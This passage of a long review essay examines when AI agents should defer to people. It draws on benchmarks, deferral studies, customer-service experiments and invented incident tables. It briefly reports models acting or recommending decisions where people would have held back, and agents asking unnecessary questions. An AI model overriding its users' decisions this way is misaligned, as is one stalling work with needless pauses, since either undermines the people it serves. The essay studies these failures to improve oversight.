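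Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, as it should if it recognises when it is unsure. But Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. These percentages also depend on how Claude interpreted the sessions, because it did the classifying.

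### What an idle agent costs

Waiting for people can take up much of an agent's time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Fortune's account of the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

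Without any of that waiting, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time. Faster answers could save at most that difference, and the real loss may be far smaller.

Suppose an engineer runs five agents, each of which works for two minutes and then needs two minutes of the engineer's attention. The engineer takes ten minutes to deal with all five, so each agent works for two minutes and is held up for eight, or 80% of the time. With only two agents, each would be held up for 50% of the time, but the same amount of work would get done because the engineer is fully occupied in both cases.

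Asking fewer questions would help much more. If each of the five agents worked for four minutes between questions, they would get twice as much done, although each would still spend 60% of its time waiting. The 80% figure is therefore better evidence that attention is scarce than that waiting is harmful. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

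By the study's estimate, reading everything their agents produce in a week would take Anthropic's engineers and researchers 424 hours, and a week has only 168. The agents are also bad at showing which requests matter. One engineer, quoted by Hochstein, compared them to children who announce that "it's an emergency that my juice box is opened" in the same tone as a child with a bleeding finger. An engineer can't start with the request where delay would do the most harm if every request sounds equally urgent.

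People are also slow to answer because they have stopped watching. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. The participants found it hard to predict how long an agent would run. One said it could finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven reported switching to other work, and seven reported using their phones or social media, where some stayed longer than they intended. The user may therefore not be watching when an agent asks a question halfway through a run.

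Pu and colleagues built a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent has made and suggests ideas to explore while the agent keeps working. In a trial, the 16 participants switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but they reported a higher mental workload. A person can see a questionable decision without the agent having to stop, but a warning that appears after the agent has acted helps only if somebody can still undo the action.

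### Stepping in on an AI's customer chats

In customer service, the AI often acts first and the person holds back. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Of 647 customer-service workers, 345 were randomly assigned to answer all their chats themselves. The other 302 supervised an AI agent that answered standard enquiries, and answered the rest themselves. They could take over from the AI at any time, and a monitoring program called them in when it detected that the AI could not handle a chat or that the customer was frustrated.

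Because the assignment was random, comparing the two groups shows the effect of having the AI answer first with a person as backup. Standard enquiries took about 15% less time, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The number of customers who came back about the same problem within a week did not clearly change. Ratings for the other chats, which people always answered, rose by 0.09 points, possibly because workers with the AI switched away from those chats less often. Across all chats, the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

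Wang and colleagues did not randomise the comparison between early and late intervention. They sorted the 11,069 chats the AI had handled by whether and why a person took over, then matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The table shows the differences. The paper treats changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages, which exaggerates some of them, so the durations here are converted to actual percentages.

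| Who took over, and why | Share of AI chats | Duration | Rating | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker, when the program detected that the AI was out of its depth | 44% | 21% longer | 0.01 lower | No clear change |
| A worker, without being called | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points fewer |
| A worker, when the program detected frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 0.93 lower | 6.0 points more |
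| Nobody | 35% | 48% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

Workers who stepped in without being called usually did so early, while the customer was only moderately unhappy. The program tended to detect frustration late in the chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier intervention limits the damage.

The ratings support that conclusion only weakly. Few customers left a rating, and the gap of 0.40 points between the two kinds of takeover is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The difference of about nine percentage points in the share of customers who came back is much less likely to be due to chance.

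Even so, the two groups of customers may have differed from the start. The program picked out people who were already frustrated, many of whom might have given a human a low rating too. The matched chats weren't selected for frustration, and matching on twelve characteristics of the chat, customer and worker can't fully correct for that. Workers may also have taken over the chats that looked easiest to save. To isolate the effect of timing, Alibaba could have the program call a worker at the first sign of frustration in a randomly chosen half of chats and use the existing threshold in the rest.

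Late interventions also account for only a small part of the drop in ratings. Weighting each row of the table by its share of chats attributes roughly two-thirds of the drop to chats in which nobody took over. Those customers came back no more often than others, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would have. Wang and colleagues suspect that these customers disliked how the AI communicated. Calling a worker sooner when a customer becomes frustrated would not fix that, though a newer model than Alibaba's 2024 system might.

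After late calls, the workers also sent about nine messages instead of ten and took less initiative in finding a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats could no longer be saved. Pay may have contributed, because ratings affected workers' bonuses for the chats they always answered themselves but apparently not for the standard enquiries. A person who gets control too late may have less reason to try, as well as less time.

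### Which pauses are worth having

An agent has the strongest case for acting without asking when a step is small and easy to undo. People approve such steps almost automatically, and each request distracts them from other work. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day and paused only before irreversible ones would send an engineer about four requests, which the engineer is much more likely to read than 500.

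Whether an agent should wait depends on what the person knows. An automated check can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it may not have the information that the old version of a web service lacks a feature launched that morning. When users interrupt Claude to supply missing context, it is often of this kind. This is a reason for the agent to ask about its plan before it has done much work, and to run routine commands without asking.

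Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Colleagues who stood outside a meeting room did not get that time back, and a customer who has lost patience may not return. An agent that pauses before irreversible actions should treat a long silence during an outage as one of them.

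## Tests of whether language models choose the right moment

Anthropic and OpenAI largely let their models judge how long to wait for a person. Researchers have begun to test that judgment, usually by replaying a recorded conversation or task and checking when the model steps in. One of the most thorough tests uses group chat, where little is at stake but people can say exactly when they would have welcomed help.

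### Replaying a group chat

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, built a benchmark called PITCH from 35 typed conversations. Groups of two to four people spent 15 to 25 minutes planning a trip or event, or discussing a research topic. Afterwards they wrote factual messages that an AI agent could usefully have added, such as train times or the findings of a paper.

For each of the 384 messages, members of the group marked the turn after which it should ideally have appeared. They also marked a range of acceptable turns, from the first at which the message would have been relevant to the last at which it would still have been useful. They could reject a message, but did so in only 44 of 1,091 judgments. They then saw one another's choices and could change their own.

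The researchers tested 15 models, most of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model received a prewritten message and chose only when to insert it. In the most realistic version, the model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to insert the message. Once it answered "yes", it could not change its decision. In a second version, the model could look five turns ahead, and in a third it read the whole conversation before picking a turn. People recruited online, who had not taken part in the conversations, also did the turn-by-turn version.

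| Who chose the turn | Matched someone's ideal turn | Within someone's range | Within everyone's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, looking five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, reading the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Lay people, turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the 296 messages for which everyone's ranges overlapped.

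When models could read the whole conversation before choosing a moment, their choice pleased about as much of the group as a participant's own choice did. When they had to decide turn by turn, they mostly spoke too early. Their message came before anyone's range had started in 46.4% of cases, and after everyone's range had ended in only 1.0%. On average, models spoke 27% of the way through the conversation, while participants placed the messages about halfway through.

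When models worked turn by turn, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning did best, matching an ideal turn for 32.8% of messages, and gpt-oss-120b with reasoning did worst, at 6.2%. When models could read everything, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 64.8%.

Lay people also tended to speak too early, in 39.7% of cases. They chose the ideal turn five points more often than the average model, but the gap could be due to chance whether they made 192 placements or 331 (the paper gives both numbers). The best model did better than the lay people. The participants had marked their ideal turns with hindsight, which neither the lay people nor the models had.

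### Why live decisions come too early

Part of the reason is that the model decides again at every turn, and a single mistaken "yes" is final. Suppose the acceptable range opens after 20 turns, and at each turn before that the model has a 3% chance of wrongly deciding to speak. It will speak too early in 46% of conversations. To speak too late, it would have to answer "no" at every turn in the range. An agent that decides every ten seconds whether to intervene in a failing web service has the same problem, since a two-minute wait gives it a dozen chances to act too soon.

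The models' reasoning also seems to have included little about waiting. Wang and colleagues used another model to classify the reasoning behind 4,349 turn-by-turn runs. In 92.8% of the justifications for speaking, the only reason given was that the message was relevant to the current turn. Explicit consideration of waiting for a better moment appeared in 0.14%, or about six runs.

The wording of the task may have encouraged the models to answer early. They were asked whether to insert the message now, but weren't told that they would be asked again after the next turn. Lay people had a button marked "Continue", which made it obvious that they could wait, and they earned a bonus for choosing a moment within the range. Telling the models that they could wait might prevent some of the early answers.

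Another remedy is to have fixed rules, rather than the model, control the waiting. In *Jarvis*, Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) built a meeting assistant that listens for facts that people lack or get wrong and that a shared document could settle. A language model flags the problem, and another check looks for signs that the group has already fixed it. The rules then set a deferral window of several turns, and the assistant may speak only if the problem persists through it.

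In scripted meetings with 4,320 planted events, the assistant stayed silent in 97% of cases where the speakers corrected themselves. It spoke up in 91% of cases where the group lacked a fact and 77% of cases where nobody corrected an error. Many of the errors it missed involved facts from other documents, which it could not check. The 97% figure depends on how soon the scripted speakers correct themselves, and real colleagues might take longer.

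### When the reference answers disagree

A benchmark needs reference answers, and people may not agree on them. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators read the same record of an AI agent fixing a software bug in 56 steps. Each marked the steps where someone should have told the agent to pause, reconsider its approach or clarify what it was unsure of.

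The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 steps. They never all flagged the same step, and two of them agreed on only six. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.047, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Such disagreement makes a model's score harder to interpret. A common measure for this kind of task is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. If the annotator who flagged eight steps supplied the reference answers, the other two annotators would score 0.43 and 0.26. A model that scored 0.3 would therefore be about as close to the reference as another trained person, even though its score would look poor.

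The study is small, and the task was hard to explain. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 steps and had to start again with clearer instructions. The annotators marked single steps, so two who chose neighbouring steps counted as disagreeing completely. Modgil has since corrected the paper's explanation of why an automatic monitor kept raising alarms, but the correction doesn't affect the annotators' results.

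People agree much better on some related questions, such as whether to intervene at all, which is easier to settle than when. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), two annotators who judged whether an agent's run called for intervention reached a kappa of 0.97 (kappa is a similar measure of agreement). One of them also agreed closely with a rule-based automatic overseer.

A test can include timing by checking whether a model's chosen turn falls within the range people consider acceptable, which is a more stable reference than their ideal turns. Before PITCH participants saw one another's choices, a participant's ideal turn matched that of 31% of the others in the group on average, but it fell within the acceptable range of 68%. The ranges typically covered only about a tenth of the conversation, so their width alone probably doesn't explain the higher agreement.

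These ranges don't remove every disagreement. For 23% of the messages, no turn fell within everyone's range. Some messages had two good moments. One snack suggestion, for example, suited both the first mention of food and a later return to the subject. Counting a turn as correct if it falls within anyone's range is generous, because a model can please one person and annoy the rest. Measured more strictly, by the share of the group that each placement satisfied, models deciding turn by turn averaged 34.5%.

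Some moments within an acceptable range can also be better than others. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of instructors guiding people through physical tasks such as making coffee. They placed each of 79 instructor remarks at six possible times and had three researchers rate the timing from 0 to 10. A score that peaked at the preferred moment and declined towards the edges of the range had an average correlation of 0.83 with the ratings, compared with 0.65 for a score that treated every moment in the range as equally good.

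Zhao and colleagues also separated necessary remarks from optional ones, for which silence is just as acceptable. When people worked at their own pace, only 13% of completed steps required a remark, compared with 66% when an instructor led them through the task. A benchmark that required a remark after every completed step would penalise models for staying silent when silence was acceptable.

Another approach is to label moments by the expected effect of intervening. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) used a language model to label each step of a coding agent's work by whether intervening would make the agent more likely to finish the task than letting it continue. If the agent had already begun to correct its own mistake, the correct label was not to intervene. These labels have a clear meaning, but the labelling model saw only what happened without the intervention and had to guess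 what would have happened with it.

### Leaving the decision to the user

Other benchmarks test whether a model leaves a decision to the person at all. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes 500 invented requests in which a user asks the model to make an important life decision. The user promises to act on the answer and gives a reason for handing over the decision, such as stress. OpenAI's o3 model scored each reply, deducting points for specified faults.

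The 25 models averaged 39.2% on this test. Averages by developer were 59.5% for Anthropic, 42.5% for Google, 30.3% for Meta, 26.1% for OpenAI and 17.8% for xAI. Models from one developer could differ just as much. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. A typical reply expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

These scores cover models from 2025 and earlier, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. They also count only one kind of error, so a model that handed back every decision would probably score well, even when the user badly needed an answer. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against trying to maximise the score.

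*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) counted how often models acted when human annotators would have held back, and how often they held back when the annotators would have acted. Ten models read 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action such as deleting a file, and chose whether to go ahead, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash each agreed with the annotators about 76% of the time on whether to act. Flash-Lite went ahead in 20% of the cases where the annotators would have held back, compared with 25% for 3.6 Flash, but it held back more often than 3.6 Flash when the annotators would have acted.

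A rule can also agree with annotators often while ignoring important features of a scenario. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action.

Every model also stopped to ask less often when carrying out the tasks with simulated tools than when judging a proposed action. Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two versions of the task differed in several ways, but a questionnaire is evidently a poor guide to how often an agent will wait for its user.

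### Handing over to the better-placed partner

We learn little from how often an agent involves a person unless we know whether the person could do better. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a small maze to control this. A model and a person each had a token, and the team won when either token reached the exit. On each turn, the model could move its own token or give the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The starting positions made the model's route two moves shorter than the person's, the same length, or two moves longer.

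The table gives the share of games in which the model handed the first move to the person.

| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model closer | Equal routes | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three capable models let the person act first mainly when the person was closer to the exit. Command R, an older and much weaker model, involved the person more often overall, but its choices did not depend on who had the shorter route. It would have looked like the best collaborator if the models had been judged only by how often they involved the person.

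The human participants were four of the paper's authors, who knew what the experiment was testing. This hardly affects the table, because the model made its first choice before any of them had moved. A bigger limitation is that the prompts described the partner only as a teammate, so the results don't show how models treat people in particular.

None of the models let the person move first without suggesting a direction. That was reasonable because the model had the whole map and the person could see only part of the maze. An agent watching a web service often knows less than the person, so it can't compare the two options before choosing. The people in the maze also always took their turn, so the models never had to decide how long to wait.

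### Scoring a deferral window

These results suggest four measures for an agent that waits. The *pre-emption rate* is how often the agent acted when the person would have handled the incident well and in time. The *missed-intervention rate* is how often the agent waited too long when the person would not have handled the incident in time. The third measure is the loss caused by delay, and the fourth is how much the agent's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed waiting period.

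Tests need to measure both how often a model makes necessary remarks on time and what share of its remarks are appropriate and well timed. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of their guidance agent in which a model simply chose whether to speak. It scored 0.12 out of 1 for making necessary remarks on time without being asked, while their full agent scored 0.05. But it made about 15 unprompted remarks a minute, only 2% of which were appropriate and well timed. The full agent made 1.3 a minute.

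These ten invented incidents show how two agents can be equally accurate even though one makes much more harmful mistakes. In the first seven, the engineer would have fixed the service before serious harm began. In the last three, the agent needed to act. Each agent's cells give its deferral window in minutes and the result.

| Incident | Engineer would act at | Serious harm begins at | Agent A | Agent B |
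|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 min | 10 min | 2: engineer acts | 5: engineer acts |
| 2 | 2 min | 10 min | 3: engineer acts | 4: engineer acts |
| 3 | 2 min | 8 min | 3: engineer acts | 5: engineer acts |
| 4 | 3 min | 12 min | 1: pre-emption | 5: engineer acts |
| 5 | 3 min | 6 min | 4: engineer acts | 4: engineer acts |
| 6 | 4 min | 15 min | 2: pre-emption | 6: engineer acts |
| 7 | 6 min | 15 min | 3: pre-emption | 5: pre-emption |
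| 8 | Never | 4 min | 2: agent acts in time | 6: missed intervention |
| 9 | Never | 5 min | 1: agent acts in time | 7: missed intervention |
| 10 | 12 min | 8 min | 3: agent acts in time | 6: agent acts in time |

Suppose an agent loses 20 points for pre-empting a human, as in the earlier worked examples, and 100 for missing an intervention. It also loses a point for each minute that passes before somebody acts or serious harm begins. The best fixed window for these incidents is three minutes.

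| | Agent A | Agent B | Fixed window of 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pre-emptions | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Missed interventions | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Cost of delay | 20 points | 35 points | 26 points |
| Total cost | 80 points | 255 points | 66 points |

Agent B's total penalty is more than three times Agent A's, although both are right seven times out of ten. Agent B would have the lower total only if the penalty for a pre-emption were at least eight points higher than for a missed intervention, as it might be if restoring the old version destroyed data.

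Agent A loses 14 points more than the fixed three-minute window and Agent B loses 189 more, so the company would do better to use that window than rely on either agent's judgment. An agent with perfect foresight would lose only 21 points, so good judgment could save up to 45 points compared with the fixed window. In a real evaluation, the designer should choose the fixed window on one set of incidents and compare it with the agent on another, because choosing and testing it on the same incidents would give it an unfair advantage.

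The table also relies on knowing when the engineer would have acted without the agent. Because of censoring, a real evaluation would need incidents from a silent trial, like the one with masked sepsis alerts.

### What a replay leaves out

People in a replayed conversation cannot react to the agent. If a model adds hotel prices at turn 12 of a PITCH conversation, turn 13 stays the same. A real group might have started discussing hotels, which would have made the early message well timed, or it might have lost its train of thought. The test also treats each message separately, so it can't show whether people would tire of an agent that had already interrupted four times.

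Replaying an agent's recorded work has the same problem. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) describe a user who scolded a coding agent for committing a change too early. If a new agent doesn't commit early, the recorded complaint makes no sense. They therefore built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions. A language model infers what the user wanted and what triggered each request, then writes replies that fit the new agent's actions.

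The simulated users were better than three alternatives at favouring agents that avoided the mistakes the real user had objected to. But in 52% of replays they asked for work the real user had never requested, and in 33% they asked for something too soon. A simulated engineer who steps in too soon would make a patient agent look better than it is. The simulated users also reply every time the agent finishes a turn, so the replays never include a user who is away.

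Counting turns is also a poor substitute for measuring minutes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a language model normally processes text without any sense of how much time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often ignored the time between messages when choosing whether to use a tool. In a chat replay, each new turn prompts the model to reconsider. But when an engineer is silent, no new message arrives, and the agent will do nothing at 2:04 unless the surrounding software wakes it and supplies the time. A test of a deferral window therefore has to include that software and a real clock.

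Live trials let people react to the assistant. Oh and colleagues ran their meeting assistant in video calls with 23 participants, and 85% of its interventions came within two turns of the problem. Participants preferred an assistant that raised its hand before speaking. Together, the assistant and the participants resolved 74% of the planted errors, but it is unclear from that figure how many the participants would have caught alone. A trial could measure this by silencing the assistant for a random half of the errors, much as Leisman and colleagues withheld sepsis reminders in alternate weeks.

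## Training an agent to set its own waiting time

In the invented incidents, a fixed three-minute window did better than either agent's judgment. But the best window depends on whether the engineer is at the keyboard or asleep, so a system that learned to tell these situations apart could do even better. Most attempts to teach timing start from records of what people did, which are hard to use because the system that made them often acted on its own timer.

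### A delay fitted to reading time

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early system with a learned delay. LookOut was an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 sample messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the text for a date and time and opened the calendar with an appointment filled in.

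The threshold for acting depended on what a right or wrong guess was worth:

threshold = harm from an unwanted action / (harm from an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one)

If an unwanted calendar window does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut should open the window only when the probability that the user wants it is above 75%. At middling probabilities, it asked the user first. If the user didn't answer, it apologised and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when the probability was higher or when it detected the user saying "hmmm".

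Even a calendar the user wants is a distraction if it opens while they are still reading. Horvitz therefore measured how long several users looked at a message before they opened the scheduling tool themselves. The time rose with message length along an S-shaped curve, and it never exceeded ten seconds in the sample the paper plots. LookOut used a standard curve by default, but it could also fit a curve to the user's own reading times, or the user could set a fixed delay.

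The personal curve came only from messages for which the user had opened the scheduling tool. It therefore estimated how long this user takes when they do act, while the text classifier estimated whether they would act. That division suits an email assistant, but an agent waiting for an engineer has to estimate both together, because every silent minute makes it less likely that the engineer will act at all. Horvitz doesn't report whether users preferred the fitted delays to a fixed one.

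### Predicting when people will step in

CowCorpus is a much larger record of people sharing work with an agent. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) built it for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* by asking 20 people to do 20 web tasks each, such as finding a flight within a budget. An agent proposed and carried out steps in the browser, and the person could pause it or take over. The 400 sessions contain over 4,200 actions. The paper attributes 1,476 of them to people, but its averages per session imply only about 500.

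People stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and handle pages the agent couldn't. Some almost never stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some took over often, and others took over briefly and handed control back.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each step, whether the person would intervene. They left out people who almost never intervened. People intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates in the paper.

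| Model | Steps flagged | Flags that were right | All steps classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags a step | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 222 | 34 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 16 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, not trained on CowCorpus | 67 | 12 | 68.1% |

According to the paper's summary, training improved accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4%. The lower figure is Gemma's percentage-point increase, from 23.9% to 85.3%. A program that never flagged anything would also have scored 85.3%, and most of the gain came from learning to flag less often. The trained model did learn something about timing, since half its flags were right, compared with about 15% for random flags. But it missed 29 of the 37 moments when people stepped in. On a score that also penalises early false alarms, it was barely ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at 0.303 against 0.293.

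Users liked the resulting agent more than one would expect from these figures. Guo and colleagues built trained models into the web agent so that it asked for help only when it expected the person to step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier version. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, and no comparison group used the old one at the same time. People may also have liked being asked less often, whatever the timing. A comparison group whose agent asked equally often but at random moments would separate the effect of timing from that of frequency. Bailey and colleagues used a similar control when they gave students' partners the same help on the same schedule.

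Another limitation of the recordings is how little time people had to object. According to *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025), the tool that Guo and colleagues used shows each proposed step for at most five seconds, then carries it out unless the person objects. Someone who needed eight seconds to spot the wrong button is therefore recorded as not stepping in, the same as someone who was content with the step.

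USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, describes a way for robots to learn from a few expert interventions. It treats the periods when the expert did not intervene as evidence that the robot's actions were good enough. This is reasonable if the expert could intervene at any time, but much less so if the expert had only five seconds to do it.

### Learning to defer

A more formal approach in machine learning, called *learning to defer*, trains a model both to make decisions and to pass some of them to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave one of the founding versions. Ideally, the model passes on a case when the person is at least as likely to be right about it. If a model has an 80% chance of reading an X-ray correctly and a radiologist would be right 85% of the time on similar images, the radiologist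 should read it.

The rule has no term for time. It would pass on the X-ray whether the radiologist took a minute or a week.

Later work by Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, adds some of what is missing by considering treatment that unfolds over many steps. Their method compares handing over now with handing over one step later, and accounts for each choice's long-term effects on the patient. However, the clinician in their model acts as soon as the case is handed over.

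*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) allows for the person's reliability to change during the day. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's model tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and sends fewer cases to a person who is doing badly. In tests with simulated experts, it was more accurate than a method that ignored time.

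*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a theory of waiting. In its model, cases join a queue for an expert, and each one loses value while it waits. The system passes a case to the expert only if the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the total loss from asking, including the loss from delaying later cases. The system therefore answers more cases itself when the queue is long.

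In all of these methods, when a case goes to the person, the decision stays with the person. The H(5)A strategy of Scerri and colleagues has a deferral window, after which the machine takes the decision back, but none of these methods has one.

### Rewards that include delay

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries many courses of action and learns from a numerical reward. If delay lowers the reward, the system can learn to allow for the delay. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant this way in *Timing the Message* to give spoken warnings to a simulated pilot and a simulated driver. The pilot had to land a spacecraft without entering danger zones that only the assistant could see, and the driver had to avoid cars merging onto a motorway.

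A spoken warning takes about 0.3 seconds a word, and the listener then needs time to react, which in these simulations was two time steps, or roughly 0.6 seconds. The table shows how often the pilot and driver succeeded when the assistant was trained to allow for these delays and when it was not.

| What the training assumed | Pilot succeeded | Driver succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and reaction are both instant | 22% | 28% |
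| Speech takes time, reaction is instant | 94% | 87% |
| Speech and reaction both take time | 97% | 93% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing for the time it takes to speak. Allowing for reaction time as well added a few more points, but in the driving task that extra gain is uncertain because results varied between training runs.

The assistant did much better when people reacted faster than expected than when they reacted slower. After training with reaction times that averaged two steps, it succeeded at least 96% of the time in the landing task when the pilot took two steps or fewer, but never when the pilot took three. Training for a three-step delay raised the success rate only to 11%, so the task was nearly impossible with a pilot that slow. A designer who is unsure how quickly people react should overestimate the delay rather than underestimate it, though some deadlines are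 too short for any warning to work. All the people in these tests were simulated.

Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent when to involve a person in a longer task. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, call their method ReHAC. At each step of a research question or coding problem, a small language model assigns the step to the person or to the agent. Its reward is

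reward = score on the task − λ × number of steps given to the person

where λ sets how much each human step costs. On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReHAC earned a higher reward than an agent that was simply told to ask for help when it needed it. With λ at 0.06, it used people about 30% more than that agent did, and with λ at 0.10 about 20% less.

The learned policy also adjusted to the task. In simulations with λ at 0.08, the human intervention rate was 51% on the Wikipedia questions and 4% on database coding. A model that learned by copying the best choices in the records did well on the training questions but poorly on new ones.

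ReHAC applies the same penalty to each request for human input, whether the person replies in ten seconds or the next day. Electric Elves users took anywhere from minutes to days to answer, so the number of requests would have been a poor measure of the harm caused by waiting. Penalizing the delay itself would fix this, but the designer would then need to know how long people take to respond.

### What the log hides

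Suppose an agent watching a web service always gives the engineer 60 seconds to act before it acts itself. In its log of 100 incidents, the engineer acted first in 40, after 27 seconds on average, and the agent acted in the other 60.

The 27-second average includes only responses that came before the agent acted, so it could never exceed 60 seconds, however slow the engineers were. It therefore does not measure their typical response time.

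The other 60 incidents are also informative, because in each of them the engineer went a full minute without acting. If the response rate is constant, the best estimate of the average response time is the total time the agent spent waiting, divided by the number of times an engineer acted:

(40 × 27 + 60 × 60) / 40 = 117 seconds

This estimate is more than four times the naive figure. It is based on only 40 responses, so it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86 to 160 seconds.

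The log can test the assumption of a constant rate only for the first minute. The assumption holds up well there, since an average of 117 seconds implies that 40% of engineers act within a minute, after about 27 seconds on average. But all later responses are censored. The log would look the same whether the engineers in the other 60 incidents were about to act at 61 seconds or were all unavailable. A slightly longer window would have avoided 60 pre-emptions in the first case, but would only have prolonged the outages in the second.

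More data of the same kind would not resolve this. After 10,000 incidents with a 60-second window, the agent would have a very precise estimate of what happens in the first minute but no data on the second minute.

An agent that keeps adjusting its window can also get stuck in a mistake. If a run of slow responses leads it to conclude that engineers rarely act, it will shorten the window and see even fewer of them act. With no window, it would never see another response and could not correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues found the same problem in their queue. When the system accepts a language model's answer, no expert checks it, so a system that starts by overestimating the model's accuracy may never correct the error. Their remedy is to assume that the model is less accurate than the results so far suggest, until enough expert reviews have come in. This makes the system consult the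 expert more at the start, when it has the fewest reviews to go on.

### Lengthening the window on purpose

A waiting agent can do the equivalent by waiting longer than usual in some randomly chosen incidents. Suppose it uses a three-minute window for 100 further incidents, with these invented results.

| Minute | Engineers who had not yet acted | Acted during that minute | Expected at the first minute's rate |
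|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 60 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 48 | 3 | 19 |

The response rate falls from 0.51 a minute to 0.22 and then to 0.06, as we would expect if some of the engineers were away.

This difference greatly affects how long the agent should wait. In the second worked example, the engineer's repair is worth 20 points more than the agent's and each minute of delay loses 2 points, so under the stopping rule the agent should wait as long as the response rate is above 0.1 a minute. At the original log's constant rate of 0.51, the agent would wait indefinitely. The data from the longer windows suggest that it should stop waiting after about two minutes.

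Three responses are too few to tell whether the agent should wait through the third minute. The true share of engineers who act in that minute could be from about 1% to 17%, and waiting is worthwhile if the share is above roughly 10%. The agent should therefore keep waiting three minutes in some cases until it has more data.

Such a trial need not lose many points. In the first worked example, a ten-minute window lost 1.6 points more than the best one, so using it in one incident out of ten would increase the average loss by 0.16 points per incident.

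Trying a longer wait is safe only where the damage grows slowly and the agent's fix will still work after it. An agent that guards a payment system might never be able to try one. The designer could instead look for evidence elsewhere, such as in records from before the agent existed, or have the agent take a mild step at 60 seconds, such as diverting some customers to the backup server, while the engineer still has time to make the repair. But the mild step may change how the engineer responds, because a fault that harms fewer customers is less urgent.

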